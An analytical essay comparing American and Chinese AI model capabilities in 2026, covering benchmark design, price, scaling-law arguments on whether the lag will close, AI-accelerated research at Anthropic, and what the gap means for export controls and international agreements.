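**Public and held-out tests.** A developer can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on a public test's questions or very similar ones. This is difficult when the tester keeps the questions or answers secret. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.AI had described GLM-5.2 as between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to well-known tests at the expense of other abilities.

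Changes to the Artificial Analysis index came close to an experiment in how the choice of tests affects the measured gap. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models were scoring near its maximum, and gave more weight to held-out tests "to prevent gaming". On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, with 60% of the weight on private questions or answers. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader widened from three points to 12, although no new model had come out.

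Secrecy probably explains only part of that jump. The share of private material was already 45% before version 5, which also added longer and harder tasks. Not every American model did well on the new private tests. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether models can change the code of real projects in ways the maintainers would accept. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on it, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7% (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*).

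UK AISI found that Chinese models lagged further behind on its simulated network, which is a long task, than on narrow hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old. Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 32 steps in a row 52% of the time, but at 95% per step it does so 19% of the time.

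Developers choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results. It also checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. CAISI is still an American government body, and its methods could put some models at a disadvantage. For example, it limits how much text a model may process on each agent task, which may hurt models that reason at great length. But it also used a prompt supplied by Z.AI that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5–10%, so it was not trying to make the model look bad.

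Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, found that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The same article cites a Stanford University report that found a 2.7% gap in March, and an estimate by Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University that Chinese models lag by two to three months.

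Less than three weeks later, V4.1 Flash scored 32 points on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, 45% below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Even the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 21% behind the leader. A percentage gap is hard to convert into months without knowing how hard the test is, because almost every recent model scores close to the maximum on an easy test.

Reports of near parity also predate these models. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) put the American lead at less than three months in mid-2025. CAISI's tests give the better estimate of general ability because they cover several fields and include private tasks, but Arena's votes may be more relevant to a company that wants a website built.

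### The position in November and December 2026

The gap on the Intelligence Index grew by half in less than six weeks. The October scores come from Artificial Analysis, and the December scores come from *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

| | 27 October | Early December |
|---|---|---|
| Best American model | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 |
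| Best Chinese model | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | MiniMax-M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 |
| Gap | 12 points | 18 points |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now hold the top ten places on the index. In January a Chinese model ranked fifth, four points behind the leader, though on an older and easier version.

The lag in time has grown much less than the gap in points. A follower that makes no progress falls one month further behind each month, so the lag on this index cannot have grown by more than six weeks since late October. Most of the six-point increase in the gap came from a burst of American releases in November.

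Chinese models also improved on some of the hardest tests. When Artificial Analysis introduced Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. MiniMax-M4, released on 3 December, scored 43%, up from less than 1% for its predecessor, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026).

The nine-month figure in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) is a warning about how far Chinese models may fall behind, not a measurement. Converting the December scores into months would require scores on the same version of the test for American models from early 2026. A reasonable estimate is that Chinese models lag by about six to eight months in general ability. CAISI measured a lag of eight months in the spring and six in the summer. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months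 behind, and American models have pulled further ahead since.

### American models that outsiders cannot use

Public comparisons date each model from its release, but a laboratory may have used it for months by then. If the leader keeps a model to itself for a months and the follower does so for b months, then

lag between laboratories = lag between releases + a − b

Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Selected organisations got access on 7 April. The general public got Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, on 9 June, three and a half months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos. If a Chinese developer released a comparable model after one month of internal use, comparing public release dates would understate the Chinese lag by two and a half months.

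Mythos does not change Kimi K3's measured lag. By scaling01's estimates, K3 scored about 155.5 on Epoch AI's index and Mythos about 161, but several public American models had already passed K3's level. Mythos does widen the capability gap, by an amount that depends on the field. In CAISI's tests, it earned 57% of the available points for exploiting browser flaws, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, but on PortBench the two were nearly level at 80% and 78%.

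In July, scaling01 suspected that American laboratories were holding back their best models, and predicted that the release of GPT-6 would end talk of China catching up. GPT-6 is now out, and the gap on the Intelligence Index has widened as he expected, but partly because the index's tests changed. Chinese developers may also be holding models back, and outsiders know even less about those models.

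### Price and actual use

A cheaper model can be the better choice even if it is months behind, and for a long time this favoured Chinese developers. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven CAISI tests. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of an average task at $0.94 for Kimi K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5.

By December the advantage had largely gone, at least on the Intelligence Index:

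| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $1.01 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 51 | $0.96 |
| MiniMax-M4 | 47 | $1.74 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 | $3.68 |
| GLM-5.4 | 42 | $5.08 |

MiniMax charges $3.10 per million output tokens, less than a third of the median for comparable models. But Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* shows that the model generated 143 million tokens to complete the index, twice the median, so using it saves less money than its price per token suggests.

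Customers consider more than a model's score. In the 30 days to early October, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It processed about 85 trillion tokens, and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 Flash was third with 55 trillion. These figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so Chinese models may not lead the market as a whole.

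Good test results do not guarantee popularity. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far. A month after its release, people had downloaded it from Hugging Face only a tenth as often as DeepSeek-R1 at the same age, and less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

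## Whether AI will follow the earlier pattern

In search, smartphones and short video, followers eventually made products good enough that most customers stopped caring who had been first. In advanced chips, SMIC is further behind TSMC than it was in 2022. Language models have so far followed neither pattern. Since 2023, Chinese developers have matched each American advance about seven months later on average, but by then American developers have advanced again. Forecasters disagree about whether the lag will shrink, stay the same or grow.

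### Why the lag might close

American and Chinese models' test scores have often converged quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford University figures showing that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model on Chatbot Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. The United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China at the time, and private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

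Abiri attributes this to the spread of methods and falling costs. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had earned their first degree in China, and many of them change jobs often. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell about tenfold between 2020 and 2022. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the original budget could train an equally good model two years later. Chinese developers have usually caught up in much less than two years, so falling costs explain only part of their speed. They have also increased their spending and learned from their rivals.

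China also has many capable developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts the three American companies at the frontier with dozens of Chinese ones and concludes that one company's failure would not set China back much. Meituan, the food-delivery company, released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026, and within weeks it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter. Gul reports that Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips, which goes beyond what DeepSeek or Huawei showed with V4. But OpenRouter's customers care a lot about price, so LongCat's popularity does not prove that those chips can produce a frontier model.

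More developers mean more chances that somebody finds a good idea, but they also divide a limited supply of chips. A country's lag depends on its best model, and ten companies with a tenth of the chips each cannot train as large a model as one company with all of them. China already has far more companies capable of imitation than the three to five that Levin's respondents saw in a typical industry, but it is short of compute.

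Gul thinks Chinese companies may instead overtake American ones field by field, as ByteDance has arguably done in video with its Seedance model. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) is pessimistic about Chinese language models but also sees an opening in video and robotics, where China's apps and factories could supply data that American firms lack.

### Tests with a ceiling

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue for convergence on mathematical grounds. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with a "meek" developer, whose spending never grows. Both benefit as chips and algorithms improve. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls according to

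loss = A × C^(−α)

where C is effective compute (the raw amount multiplied by improvements in chips and algorithms), and A and α are constants. This leaves out the part of the loss that no model can remove. The frontier developer's loss falls faster, but neither developer's can go below zero, so the difference between them eventually disappears. Chinese developers increase their spending every year, so they are better placed than the meek developer in the model.

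*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026), a follow-up paper with some of the same authors, shows that two measures of the same models can give opposite answers. Suppose that a leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year and a follower's threefold. Both start with a 20% chance of error at each step of a job, and halving that chance takes 90 times as much compute, which is roughly what one well-known scaling law implies. The last two columns of the table give the number of consecutive steps each model has a 50% chance of completing without error.

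| Years from start | Leader's error per step | Follower's error per step | Leader's longest job | Follower's longest job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 3 steps | 3 steps |
| 4 | 4.8% | 10.2% | 14 steps | 6 steps |
| 10 | 0.6% | 3.7% | 120 steps | 18 steps |
| 20 | 0.02% | 0.7% | about 4,200 steps | about 100 steps |

The gap in error rates grows for four years and then shrinks towards zero. The gap in the length of job a model can finish keeps growing, because halving even a tiny error rate doubles that length.

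The follower in this example falls another six months behind every year, by the formula 1 − h/g, and after ten years it is more than five years behind on both measures. So even where the ceiling argument holds, it implies only that the lag will stop mattering, not that it will close.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually vanishes on any measure with an upper limit. On a measure without one, leaving aside some irregular cases, it vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C. The logarithm of exponential growth is linear, so the gap between two developers with different growth rates still widens on log C. Taking the logarithm again slows both enough that the gap settles at a constant, which in this example is log(log 10 / log 3), or 0.74.

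The right way to compare the leader's model with the follower's depends on the use. A programmer who checks an AI's work every few hours cares about the error rate between checks, and will eventually notice little difference between the two. But a programmer who wants to hand over the longest possible project will always prefer the leader's model. In chess, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program is no more useful against people, though it still beats weaker programs.

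Much of the evidence for convergence comes from measures with a maximum score, such as MMLU, whereas CAISI's ability scale has no maximum. Fogelson and colleagues also cite evidence that the general ability behind test scores rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If so, a gap in ability would keep growing as long as one side's compute grew faster than the other's.

The theory is little help in predicting the next few years, because even a gap that eventually vanishes usually grows first, as it does in the table. The model also assumes that both sides share improvements in algorithms. If the leader keeps its improvements secret, convergence takes longer, but it still happens on measures with a ceiling as long as some progress reaches everyone.

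### Why the lag might hold

If ability depends only on effective compute, and the leader has R times as much as the follower, then

lag in years = log R / log g

where g is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. With the leader growing tenfold a year, as in the table, a tenfold disadvantage means a lag of 12 months. If distillation makes the follower's compute go three times as far, R falls to 3.3 and the lag to about six months. The lag then stays there for as long as R does.

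In "Keeping up with the GPTs", Epoch AI considers three ways developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compensate: inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' models. An improvement that helps both sides equally leaves the gap unchanged, so each approach narrows it only if it helps the followers more.

Having few chips may make a follower more inventive, because it has to be efficient and loses less when a risky design fails in training. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a company with more chips can test more ideas. Some inventions also save more compute at larger scale, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The leaders can also pay researchers more. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and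 Google developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, all with plenty of compute. Epoch AI therefore expects the leaders to invent faster.

Followers can sometimes copy an AI system quickly. After DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team used a general description of it to build a similar system within seven months. The team's system scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. But a follower that learned every detail on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Z.AI also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could get most of the answers by copying.

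Knowledge also spreads in both directions between leaders and followers, as it did when American laboratories adopted DeepSeek's methods. Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, and from universities and smaller companies to the leaders. Replication therefore reduces R less than it would if only the follower could learn.

Of the three methods, training on a rival's answers helps the follower most, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. But Epoch AI doubts that all three together would close a tenfold gap. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, and is less certain about the period after that.

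This is a good explanation of why the lag has been so steady, but it assumes that Chinese compute keeps growing as fast as American compute. China's own chipmakers cannot yet supply that growth, so its developers depend on foreign chips. American rules now make those chips harder to rent as well as to buy. Better safeguards against distillation would also raise R. In the example above, losing the whole benefit of distillation would lengthen the lag from six to 12 months. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.AI, has said the gap may already be widening.

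### Why the lag might widen

The leading American companies may also be getting faster because they use their own models to do research. In earlier years, 祁 argues, a better American model could help Chinese developers because they could train their own models on its outputs. American companies are now trying to block this practice, called distillation, while using the same models to build the next ones, so less knowledge leaks out and more of it contributes to their own progress.

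The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, with access to results from unreleased models, figures on compute and staffing, and about 15 employees. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

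The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 with other laboratories' models included. Most of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much real work. Mowshowitz (2026) also points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is hard to see in public models alone. It becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included.

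Reasoning models are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. But METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, when reasoning models had already arrived, so their invention alone cannot explain a further doubling.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

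1. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. To double the total without extra compute, better methods have to arrive about two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four- to ninefold.
3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra arrives at a speed-up of roughly ten times, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

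The same square-root rule shows why AI-led research could hurt a follower with few chips. Suppose the follower has as many good researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute. While people do the research, it discovers methods at √(1 × 0.1), or 32%, of the leader's rate. Once AI does the research, the number of researchers it can run also depends on compute, and the rate falls to √(0.1 × 0.1), or 10%. Copying the leader would offset some of this, but the follower's AI researchers would also be weaker.

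### How faster progress changes the gap

Suppose the leader has been gaining two points a month on some index, and the follower trails by seven months, or 14 points. The leader then doubles its pace to four points a month. In one case the follower also doubles its pace seven months later, and in the other it stays at two points a month.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Lag and gap if the follower also speeds up | Lag and gap if it does not |
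|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months, 14 points | 7 months, 14 points |
| 7 | 7 months, 28 points | 7 months, 28 points |
| 14 | 7 months, 28 points | 10½ months, 42 points |
| 24 | 7 months, 28 points | 15½ months, 62 points |

In both cases the gap doubles within seven months while the lag stays the same. The lag starts to grow only after the follower passes the level at which the leader sped up, so for the first seven months it does not show whether the follower will keep up.

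The acceleration that METR measured began 14 months before December 2026. If every leading American laboratory had doubled its pace and no Chinese one had sped up, the lag would now be about ten months, longer than the six to eight months that current tests suggest. Either Chinese developers have also sped up, or the public American models do not yet show all of the acceleration. The first explanation is plausible because Chinese laboratories can also use their own models for research. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that several are pursuing AI that improves itself.

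The 18-point gap on the Intelligence Index in early December fits either column of the table. 祁 himself says there is not yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in the speed of research. Over the next year or two, China's lag seems most likely to stay roughly steady while the capability gap grows. If the lag does change, it seems more likely to lengthen than to shorten, because Chinese developers would need more compute to keep up with AI-led research, and American policy is making compute harder to get.

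### How long the leader could slow down

A lead gives the leader time to make its models safer before a rival matches them. If the leader stopped and the follower kept improving at the leader's old pace, a seven-month lead would last seven months. If the leader instead halved its pace, the lead would last 14 months. A follower that improves half as fast as the leader would need 14 months to catch up with a leader that stopped, and would never catch up with one that halved its pace.

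The real limit could be shorter. Estimates of the lag differ by several months, Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models, and a theft of weights would end the lead at once. American companies also compete with each other. On the Intelligence Index, OpenAI's and Google's best models are only three points behind Anthropic's. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it could therefore not use most of the national lead. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

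The limit could also be longer, because a follower that catches up has nobody left to copy. Abiri quotes the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. Chinese progress would probably slow as it neared the level where the Americans had stopped.

### Protecting a lead through secrecy and controls

If a lead allows more time for safety, it may be worth protecting. Fogelson and colleagues' results support chip controls for abilities without a ceiling, where a country with more compute can stay ahead indefinitely, but controls only delay a rival when an ability has a ceiling. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes a related debate in Washington about how tightly to restrict access to the best American models.

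Secrecy also hides evidence that the public needs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed this threshold in July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

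Abiri thinks the effort to stay ahead is a mistake. He calls the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and says it rests on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down significantly, and that arriving first brings more security than rushing takes away. He rejects all three. Clear rules can even save time. Britain's scheme for testing new financial products under supervision, for instance, cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The parallel is loose, since nobody has shown that safety rules speed up the development of frontier models, and Abiri notes that a security review delayed Baidu's Ernie Bot by about six months.

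His evidence that no lead lasts is mixed. The shrinking gaps he cites come from tests with score ceilings and from the period before the acceleration at Anthropic. He is right that any single American advance loses its exclusivity within months, but American developers have stayed ahead by making new ones, and a country can keep a lead this way for years.

Abiri is more persuasive in arguing that a lead gives little protection against some dangers. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, a seven-month lead means that the rival has the same ability seven months later, and perhaps so does anyone who downloads the rival's weights. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, reaches a similar view from the opposite political direction. He sees Chinese AI as a serious threat to American security and worries about distillation and banned chips, but he wants Washington to judge Chinese models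 by what they can do, regardless of how they compare with American ones. A model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model is better. He recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The department's three assessments up to June 2026 all took longer than that.

### What this means for agreements

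A government that mainly wants to protect its lead will find it hard to agree on limits with its rival. If both countries froze development at its present level, China would stay behind, and Abiri reports that Beijing opposes any framework that might contain its progress. If they instead agreed on a maximum level of capability, China could keep advancing until it reached the cap, and the United States would lose its lead. Washington has rejected such caps, arguing that authoritarian rivals would ignore them. Inspectors would also need to see some of the information about chips and training that both sides now keep secret.

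If Abiri is right that a lead soon disappears, the United States gives up little by accepting a cap, and a country that cheats gains only a few months. He blames arms-race language for the weakness of existing agreements. The only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both countries signed, was to meet again. The race has continued even as concern about the risks has grown. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes the China scholar Samm Sacks calling the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile".

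A narrow gap may make both governments more willing to negotiate, because neither can expect to stay safely ahead. It also makes an agreement harder to enforce. If dozens of companies can build dangerous models, and developers publish the weights, the two governments have to control all of those companies or monitor the chips. If the gap widens, they may need to supervise only a few American companies at the frontier, but the US will then have less reason to accept limits, while China would have more reason to want them because it would fall further behind each month without an agreement.
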